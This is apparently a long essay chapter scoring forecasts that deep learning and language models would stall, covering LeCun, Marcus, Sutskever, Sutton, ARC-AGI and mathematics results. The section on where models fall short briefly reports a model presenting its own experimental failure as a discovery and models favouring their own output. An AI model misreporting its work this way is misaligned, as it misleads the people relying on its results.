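Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, doubts language models but not neural networks in general. In January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

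ChatGPT appeared ten months later, and it and its successors answered the question correctly. Models also correctly answer the same question about trays, trolleys and other objects, so they are probably not just repeating discussions of LeCun's example, which had become famous by then. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact from text only if the fact is written down somewhere. But people often write about spilled drinks, moving vans and plates on trays, and a model that gets good at predicting such passages can work out the general rule.

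He and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the wider claim in the magazine Noema in August 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". This is a clear example of a forecast about one approach, since it leaves open any system that also learns from sight or touch. It is now very hard to test because the leading models train on images and sound as well as text, so neither their successes nor their failures show whether it is right.

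LeCun's argument of March 2023 was mathematical. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off the path to anything correct. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun called language models that generate text one token at a time "doomed" because their errors compound. If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-token answer has a 0.7 percent chance of being correct. LeCun thought the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

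The formula is right if errors are independent and never corrected. But people who write long proofs also make mistakes and go back to fix them. If a model corrects 95 percent of its errors, e falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises from 0.7 percent to 78 percent. Since 2024, models have become much better at checking their own work. They still generate text token by token, and some have produced correct proofs thousands of words long. Whether the new training counts as a "major redesign" depends on how much a method can change before it becomes a new one.

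At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, LeCun put a date on his forecast. He expected language models to last three to five years, and said that within five "nobody in their right mind" would use them as the central component of an AI system, because they lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. The forecast is about use rather than capability, so it could come true without any stall if something better appeared. There is little sign of the forecast coming true so far, as language models are more central to AI in December 2026 than they were when he spoke.

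LeCun acted on his view by leaving Meta at the end of 2025 and starting a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", networks that learn how their surroundings change, largely from video. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that language models "basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", which is a much higher standard than knowing what happens when someone pushes a table.

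### Reports of a slowdown and the end of pretraining

On 9 November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, under a headline about companies "struggling to build more advanced AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "there is no wall".

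The reporters seem to have been right about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive to run and only moderately better than GPT-4, and the company stopped offering it to software developers that summer. The stories were fairly accurate as a forecast that larger pretraining runs would bring smaller gains for a while.

Many readers took the stories as a forecast about AI in general, and that forecast failed almost immediately. Two months before the stories appeared, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 its successor, o3, solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved about 2 percent. The Information had reported that OpenAI was turning to such methods, but the headlines left this out.

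Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, made the best-known statement of this kind at the NeurIPS conference that December, when he said, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He argued that computing power keeps growing but data is limited, because "we have but one internet", and he compared its text to a fossil fuel.

Sutskever's forecast is hard to score because it contains the words "as we know it". If he meant that companies would stop pretraining, that has not happened. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind attributed much of the jump to Gemini 3 in November 2025 to better pretraining. If Sutskever meant that feeding more internet text to larger models would no longer be the main source of progress, that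 largely came true within about a year.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years of scaling were giving way to a new age of research. When listeners took this as a prediction of a stall, he corrected them in a post, writing that scaling the current methods would keep bringing improvements and "won't stall", but that "something important" would continue to be missing. His remarks therefore don't support the forecast that language models will level off soon, though people still cite them for it.

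### The AAAI survey and Richard Sutton

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. The report included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

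This survey is useful because it covers ordinary researchers as well as famous critics. But the question had no deadline, and it did not separate two different doubts. A respondent might think that current approaches need some new ideas, as almost everybody in the industry does, or that something else will have to replace them. Only the second doubt resembles the forecast that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank made about expert systems in 1984. A majority view among experts is also limited evidence, since most AI researchers in 1975 would have given neural networks no chance.

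Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more definite view. Supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In September 2025 he surprised many of them on Patel's podcast, where his view was summarized in the episode title as "LLMs are a dead end".

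Sutton argued that language models imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, they predict what a person would say, whereas an animal predicts what will happen and learns from its errors. They also have no goal in the external world that would make one action better than another. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from a day's work as an employee would. He expected systems that learn continually from experience to overtake language models, making language models another example of the bitter lesson.

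Part of this argument was already out of date, because companies were by then using reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a model has a goal and receives feedback on whether it has succeeded. Sutton's point about fixed weights is stronger. A model can keep notes and reread them, but this is a clumsy substitute for learning a skill, and most companies still update their models' weights only when they train a new version.

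LeCun and Sutton both expect a different kind of learning system, without hand-written symbols, to replace language models, while Marcus thinks symbols are essential. Their forecasts about the successor conflict, but all three could still be right that language models will fall short.

### How the forecasts score in December 2026

The table leaves out Chollet's remark, which was about progress already made, and Hinton's, which he had effectively withdrawn by 2020. A forecast can have more than one row if its parts turned out differently.

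| Forecast | Approach covered | What was not supposed to happen | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning alone | Much progress on everyday common sense | None | Refuted |
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning alone | AGI | None | Open |
| Marcus in Nautilus, 2022 | Larger versions of the same networks | Much better reasoning and truthfulness | None | Refuted on reasoning, disputed on truthfulness |
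| Marcus's bet, 2022 | All AI | Success at three tasks out of five | 2029 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Models trained on text | Knowing that an object moves with the table under it | None | Refuted |
| LeCun and Browning, 2022 | Models trained only on language | Human-level intelligence | None | Open, and hard to test |
| LeCun, 2023 | Models that write token by token | Long answers that are reliably correct | None | Mostly refuted |
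| LeCun, 2025 | Language models | Remaining the central part of AI systems | January 2030 | Open |
| Press reports, 2024 | Larger pretraining runs | Gains as large as before | None | Partly confirmed |
| Sutskever, 2024 | Pretraining on internet text | Remaining the main source of progress | None | Largely confirmed |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Current approaches, scaled up | AGI | None | Open |
| Sutton, 2025 | Language models | Staying ahead of systems that learn from experience | None | Open |

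The refuted forecasts were all about a specific task or type of error. The confirmed ones were about a single stage of training, and the people who made them mostly expected progress to continue by other means. Nearly all the forecasts about AGI remain unresolved, partly because the critics gave no date and partly because there is no agreed definition of AGI. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A critic can accept every fact behind that description and still maintain that the model is not AGI.

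### What models can do by the end of 2026

Mathematics has changed the most. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

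A single OpenAI model accounts for many of the new results. In October it settled or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems that the company had posed. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it completely solved 63 percent of these and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which need persistence more than insight. djbinder found that, among the 300 best-known problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human results in the previous decade.

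These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks only interpolate between examples they have seen. A defender of that idea can reply that a new proof may recombine familiar steps from a very large body of known mathematics, but most human proofs do the same. If interpolation can settle the Riemann hypothesis, we can no longer infer much about a system's limits from the fact that it only interpolates. In 2018, Marcus had hoped that AI's greatest contributions would come in fields like automated scientific discovery, and had feared that the attention given to deep learning would keep researchers from getting there.

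In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct application for any of the October results, and he does not expect anyone to soon use one of them, a slightly faster Fourier transform. He thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful, and he is surely right.

AI's ability to do software tasks has risen more steadily. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of task a leading model could finish with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. At that rate, it would reach eight hours after 21 months. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the earlier trend and shows no sign of levelling off.

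### Where models still fall short

Models have done less well on work without a clear right answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning experiments, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the October round, the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) regard this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

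GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major discovery about what those models could do. A competent research assistant would have suspected the set-up first. No benchmark with an answer key would have caught this mistake.

The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, tended to settle for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

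Even benchmark scores vary by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led that index with 166 points and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. The 17-point gap on Epoch's own tasks between two models with nearly equal index scores suggests that the index doesn't measure something that matters at work.

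Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between how models do on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because when a computer can check an answer, a company can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and train it by rewarding the attempts that succeed. For a research plan or a museum guide, a person has to judge each attempt, which is slow, and people disagree. Using a model as the judge is cheaper, but a model that rates its own work above better work will reward the wrong attempts.

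This is the best argument the critics now have. It explains the successes in mathematics without implying that the same methods will succeed everywhere, and more computing power alone will not fix the cause it identifies, a shortage of reliable feedback. It also fits Sutton's complaint, because employees get feedback on open-ended work from clients and colleagues over many years, while current models mostly don't learn from the feedback they get.

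But performance on open-ended work is rising too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder gave a slightly later figure of 16.1 percent, eight months after the first result. Some of the gain comes from better software around the model. Epoch's best score rose from 65 to 82 percent between October and November, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task because a model could usually do it on the first try.

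Extrapolating these trends doesn't give either side a strong case. Agents still fail on five projects out of six, and the last part of a job may be much harder than the first, as Bar-Hillel warned about the words a translation program leaves unresolved. But a forecast of a stall needs evidence that progress is stopping, and a sixfold rise in the success rate in eight months is evidence of the opposite. Kapoor and his colleagues call advanced AI transformative and don't predict a stall. They expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on the technology.

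### Whether these critics fit the pattern

The only forecasts of a stall in deep learning that have come close to confirmation are about pretraining, which is one stage in building a language model. One of the best known comes from a man who denied that progress would stall. If critics of single approaches were usually right, some of their forecasts about deep learning should clearly have come true by now. Deep learning has had many critics, who are unusually well qualified, and it has lasted fourteen years, longer than expert systems did. Lack of effort could not explain any failure, because companies have spent more on deep learning than anyone has spent on any other approach.

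In fairness to the critics, most of their forecasts have no deadline, and a forecast that an approach will never reach AGI can be confirmed only after the approach has levelled off or something else has reached AGI first. Until then, it can at best be scored "open". The record of symbolic AI's critics looked much the same in 1970, with a few embarrassing mistakes about chess and a larger claim that nobody could yet settle. Dreyfus looked worse in 1968, after losing to Greenblatt's chess program, than he did in 1990.

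This defence does not help with the tasks the critics named. Marcus on common sense, and LeCun on tables and long answers, took specific failures as evidence of a deep defect. Later models overcame those failures without the changes the critics had called for, which made their explanation less likely, though still possible. Minsky and Papert made a similar mistake in supposing that whatever limited small networks would limit large ones. The critics of expert systems were more accurate because brittleness did not become less serious as the programs grew.

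So far, deep learning is only moderate evidence against the claim that forecasts about a single approach usually succeed, because the most important forecasts about it are unresolved. Three have fixed end dates: Marcus's bet with Brundage at the end of 2027, his offer to Musk in 2029, and LeCun's five-year forecast in January 2030. Only LeCun's is about a single approach. If language models are still at the centre of the best AI systems by then, he will have been wrong by the standard he set, even if those models are not as intelligent as people.

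## When a changed method counts as a new approach

Whether LeCun's forecast that language models will lose their central place in AI by January 2030 comes true depends on what still counts as a language model. The leading systems of 2026 began as text predictors, but their makers have since trained them by trial and error, had them reason at length before answering, and connected them to other programs. If such a system does something a critic said language models would never do, the critic can say that it took a new approach, while a defender can say that researchers merely extended the old one.

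### Four criteria

Someone who wants to settle such a dispute could ask whether the old and new systems share any of four things:

- Architecture is the arrangement of parts that turns an input into an output, such as a network's layers and connections.
- The learning rule is the procedure that changes the system in response to experience, such as back-propagation.
- The source of knowledge may be rules that people write, labelled examples, ordinary text, or the results of the system's own attempts.
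- The research community is the group of people who develop the approach.

The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous. In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he advised historians to identify a group of specialists first, by the conferences they attend and the work they cite, and only then to ask what its members share. Such a group might have about a hundred members. Among other things, they share a few admired solutions that serve as models for later work, as AlexNet's success at ImageNet did for deep learning.

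Defining an approach by the community that works on it is useful for writing history, but it works poorly for scoring forecasts because a community can adopt whatever works. Google DeepMind built both AlphaGo, which searches through moves, and the Gemini language models. If "the neural network approach" means anything that neural network researchers do, a forecast that it will stall is a forecast about most of AI.

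Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, focused instead on ideas in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He describes a programme as a "hard core" of ideas that researchers refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they revise when something goes wrong. Newton, for example, began with a model of a single planet circling a fixed sun. He knew the model was false and replaced it with a series of better ones, while keeping his laws of motion and gravity.

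Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, apply both philosophers' ideas to AI. They point out that a type of model is not a theory, so the comparison with Lakatos is loose. But researchers who favour neural networks behave much as he described. When a network fails, they change its settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power. Dotan and Milli include the number of layers among those settings.

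In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of deep learning is probably the idea that a system should get its abilities from data, through adjustable weights, rather than from rules that people write. His view would therefore come closest to the source-of-knowledge criterion. He also wrote that a successful version of a programme refutes the version before it, so a critic can be right that one version will stall but wrong that the whole programme will.

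One of Lakatos's examples is a nineteenth-century dispute in chemistry. William Prout had proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was 35.5 however carefully chemists purified it. Chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, which physical methods could separate but chemical ones could not. A forecast that purification would never give chlorine a whole-number weight would have been right about chemical purification but wrong about purification in general. Lakatos regarded the move to physical separation as an expansion of Prout's programme, although it required a new meaning for "pure element".

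### How the main changes work

Adding hidden layers to a perceptron changed its architecture and required a new learning rule, but the network still learned from labelled examples. A critic who had written only that "perceptrons will stall" could therefore claim to have been right if approaches are distinguished by architecture or by learning rule.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers starts with a model that already predicts text. Developers give the model questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program then gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method is central to the reasoning models of 2024 to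 2026 partly because nobody has to judge the attempts.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each question. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every attempt is average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

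Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which the training often improved results on a single attempt but did not widen the range of problems models could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256, so the study suggests that the training mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. Similarly, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that models already backtrack and check their work before the training, which mainly teaches them when to do so.

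*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving small skills can produce new large ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 90 percent per step, it will solve the whole problem about 35 percent of the time. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

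Models that reason at length use the same network for longer. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once can do little more work on a hard question than on an easy one. A reasoning model first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. The model can store intermediate results in this text, and the repeated passes supply something like the loop that Minsky thought networks needed for counting. But the written reasoning does not always show how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

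Tool use adds other programs without changing the network. Developers give the model each tool's name, required inputs and description. When the model writes a request in the right format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A model that is bad at multiplication can send the numbers to a calculator. A proof checker either accepts a proof or returns an error, which the model can use to correct the proof. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte classify all language models with tools as "neuro-symbolic", meaning they combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

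In other hybrids, the designers decide in advance how the network and the symbolic program divide the work. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, a program deduces everything it can about a diagram from fixed rules of geometry. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again.

The table shows what each change leaves in place.

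| Change | Architecture | Learning rule | Source of knowledge | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one layer to many | New | New | Same | Partly new |
| From text prediction to rewards for correct answers | Same | Still back-propagation, but with a new goal | Text, plus the results of the model's own attempts | Same |
| From immediate answers to long reasoning | Same network, used for longer | Same, unless rewards taught the model to reason | Mostly the same | Same |
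| Adding tools | Same network, with programs attached | Mostly the same | Learned weights, plus whatever the tools supply | Same |
| Joining a network to symbolic search | New | Same for the network | Learned weights and hand-written rules | Mostly the same |

### How one forecast changes its score

ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzles, is a good test case because nobody disputes the scores. Chollet thought that language models could retrieve and apply patterns they had memorised, but could not combine them into a new method when a puzzle required one. On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. The contest's grand prize required 85 percent. A simple forecast based on Chollet's view would have been that no large language model would score 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

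In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the contest's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result "new territory" and argued that more computing power could not have got GPT-4 to this level. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while another model evaluated them. On this account, o3 was a new kind of system, so its score did not refute the forecast.

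Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, rejected this type of argument in early 2025, accusing critics of changing the terminology to look less wrong. OpenAI had not published o3's design, so he pointed to DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model whose design was public. R1 predicts one token at a time, like the models the critics had dismissed, and contains no explicit symbolic reasoning. If o3 works the same way, it is a large language model and it refuted the forecast.

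| Criterion | Is o3 still a large language model? | Score for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, if its design resembles R1's | Wrong |
| Learning rule | No, if training with rewards counts as a new rule | Still standing |
| Source of knowledge | Only partly, since it also learned from its own attempts | Disputed |
| Research community | Yes | Wrong |

The run in which o3 scored 87.5 percent cost about $4,560 per puzzle at later prices, while Chollet's organisation had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Under the contest's cost limit, o3 scored below 85 percent, so the forecast held whether or not o3 counted as a new approach.

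Chollet had recommended combining deep learning with a search for programs before the result, so he did not invent his exception afterwards. He acknowledged that o3 differed from what he had in mind, but one of the differences soon looked less important. He thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that experts had labelled, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason well from rewards without any such examples. Chollet was right that larger versions of the 2023 models would not be enough, but he was wrong if he meant that a network that writes one token at a time could not succeed.

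The best test of whether a changed method is a new approach is usually whether it changes what the critic objected to. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors concerns the architecture, so new training alone does not make the approach new, and it does not defend his forecast. Sutton objected to imitation as the source of knowledge, so a success that came from rewards for correct answers partly supports him.

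### Marcus's claim about symbolic tools

Marcus says tool use has proved him right. His July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that a model that runs Python code is the kind of hybrid he had long recommended. He cites tests with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. With eight rings, the shortest solution takes 255 moves (2⁸ − 1). Models that had to list the moves themselves failed at this size, while models that could write a program did much better. xAI's Grok 4 also scored far higher on a difficult exam with tools than without them.

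Marcus made a stronger claim in 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules and concludes, "The paradigm has changed."

He deserves credit for recommending hybrids in print by 2018, when doing so was unfashionable. That year Hinton told a G7 audience that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside", and compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. But connecting a neural network to a Python interpreter, which is a program that people wrote, plainly helps.

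But Hinton was objecting to people writing down the knowledge a system needs, as they did for expert systems. When a model uses Python to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the network writes the program for that puzzle, and Python only runs it. Weak and strong models can use the same interpreter, so it is not the reason the strong ones write better programs. The if-then rules in Claude Code do not settle whether it is a hybrid either, since ordinary software surrounds every commercial network. If that software is enough to make a system a hybrid, then every commercial system is one, and a forecast that hybrids will succeed can hardly be wrong.

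A fairer test is to see how models perform without symbolic tools. The Tower of Hanoi results support Marcus, but the results in competition mathematics do not. In July 2024 AlphaProof, which uses a proof checker, and a new version of AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) presented such hybrids as the future and wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker or a geometry program. Symbolic tools are very useful, as Marcus expected, but they were not necessary for this task.

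Sutton still thinks that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the hybrid approach only a starting point. Lakatos would advise asking whether either description of today's systems leads to new predictions that come true. He dismissed attempts to redescribe a winning programme as a form of the losing one after it had won.

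### What a forecaster should fix in advance

A forecaster can prevent most of these arguments by publishing a list of allowed changes, a test and a date. For example, a forecaster might write, "By 31 December 2028, no transformer that writes one token at a time, without outside tools, will score 85 percent on a hidden set of new puzzles at less than $10 per puzzle." The list might allow more data, more layers, reinforcement learning and reasoning of any length, but no calculators, code interpreters, proof checkers or separate search programs.

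The list also has to cover less obvious changes. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell describes ARC contestants who further trained a language model on altered examples from each puzzle while it was being tested. This changed the model's weights but not its architecture, so a forecaster who thinks fixed weights are the problem should count it as a new approach. The forecast also needs a default for changes nobody has foreseen. Counting every unlisted change as a new approach makes the forecast narrow and easier to defend, while counting every one as an extension makes it much bolder.

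Since companies often keep their methods secret, the rules should rely on what outsiders can check. An examiner can switch off a model's tools and measure its costs, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell in December 2024 whether o3 contained a separate search program.

A critic who recommends a different approach should also forecast how that approach will do, using the same test and date. In 2018, Marcus could have predicted that networks alone would not pass a certain mathematics test by 2025 and that hybrids would. If only the hybrids had passed, he would have had good evidence for his diagnosis. If both had passed, he would have been right about hybrids but wrong about the limits of networks.

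## Whether the limits of one approach carry over to the field

If both neural networks and hybrids had failed Marcus's mathematics test, he would have had to ask whether they failed for separate reasons or for a shared one that would make the next approach fail too. People who expect AI to keep advancing when any one method stalls usually assume that the reasons are separate. They are often right, but part of the difference between the two kinds of forecast has nothing to do with AI.

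### What follows from logic alone

AI as a whole stalls short of a given level only if every approach does. So for the same level and time period, the whole field can't be more likely to stall than any one approach is, just as rain every day this week can't be more likely than rain on Tuesday.

Suppose there are four approaches, and each has a 70 percent chance of stalling within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all four stall is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. Now add a separate 10 percent chance of a shortage or other limit that would stall every approach at once. The chance that all four stall rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24, or about 32 percent. If the approaches always stall or succeed together, the chance is 70 percent.

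| Assumption | Chance that one named approach stalls | Chance that the whole field stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent approaches | 70 percent | 24 percent |
| The same, plus a 10 percent chance of a shared bottleneck | 73 percent | 32 percent |
| Four perfectly correlated approaches | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| One active approach, with no replacement in sight | 70 percent | Nearly 70 percent |

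If each of four independent approaches has a 70 percent chance of stalling, a critic who picks one at random and predicts that it will stall has a 70 percent chance of being right, while a critic who predicts that all four will stall has a 24 percent chance. A 70 percent success rate among critics of single approaches would therefore show only that most approaches stall. To show skill, the critics would have to pick approaches that stall more often than randomly chosen ones do. Critics who predict that the whole field will stall, using the same standard and the same deadline, are all right or all wrong together, so twenty failed forecasts of this kind count as one failure.

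In the same model, if the approaches are independent, a stall in one leaves each of the others with the same 70 percent chance of stalling. With the possible bottleneck, each approach starts with a 73 percent chance of stalling, and after three have stalled, the chance for the fourth rises only to 77 percent. A run of stalls is strong evidence against the remaining approach only if there was already good reason to suspect a common cause.

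None of this applies when the forecasts cover different periods. A forecast that no machine will do something by next year can easily be safer than a forecast that language models will never do it. Several forecasts about the whole field came true because their deadlines fell after one approach had stalled and before another had succeeded.

### The substitution argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known argument that a field outlives its methods. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traced computing through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and concluded, "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace." Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

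1. The limits of an approach come from its particular mechanism.
2. Other mechanisms can reach the same goal.
3. Researchers move to another mechanism when one stalls.
4. So the field as a whole keeps improving.

Parity, the task that Minsky and Papert made famous, shows that a limit on one method may not apply to others. A network that learns by small improvements has almost no chance of finding which of 100 bits determine the answer. But each example can be treated as an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a program can solve these equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. This takes only slightly more than 100 examples and about a million steps. Elimination also fails if a few of the answers are changed at random, and cryptographers have long assumed that this version is hard for every method.

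A critic can therefore object that some limits come from the problem rather than the approach. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue this about the search for mathematical proofs, updating an argument by Lighthill and the computer scientist Michael Rabin. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program, on any computer anyone could build, can determine for every mathematical statement whether it follows from the usual axioms. Dean and Naibo concluded that AI would not make it substantially easier to settle open mathematical questions. They thought its successes so far came from brute-force search and concerned statements that a computer can confirm by finding a single suitable object.

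They also raised the best objection to their own argument, that the questions mathematicians choose to ask may be easier than the general case. Testing whether a number is prime, for instance, has long been easier for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 than for numbers in general.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that this objection was right. The hypothesis concerns infinitely many numbers, so no single object can confirm it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. Nobody could find a proof of that length by trying every possibility. Dean and Naibo's conclusion about mathematical practice has failed, but the theorem from the 1930s still stands, and it guarantees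 one forecast about the whole field, that no machine will ever settle every mathematical question.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more general claim in 2024, that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows too large to be feasible. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in their proof. It treats the data as pairs of situations and human responses, but lets those pairs follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is far more regular than that. The same proof would show that no program can learn to sort the ImageNet photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy concludes that nobody has proved human-like AI impossible, but does not claim to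 have proved it possible.

A limit in the problem itself also gives little reason to expect machines to stall below human performance, because people face the same problem. Dean and Naibo themselves say that proofs are hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people.

The human brain is also the best evidence that more than one mechanism can reach the goal. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI programs, copies of scanned brains and improvements to human biology. Bostrom argued that having several routes makes it more likely that one will succeed. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, and the argument is likewise weaker if the routes depend on one another. For example, AI programs and simulated brains both need a lot of computing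 power.

The human brain is a strong argument against a forecast that no machine will ever match people, but almost no argument against a forecast that none will in the next ten years, because a mechanism can exist and still be out of reach. Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution on a computer would probably take more computing power than will be available for at least a century. He also warned against inferring from our own existence that evolution was likely to produce intelligence, since nobody would be around to notice if it had not.

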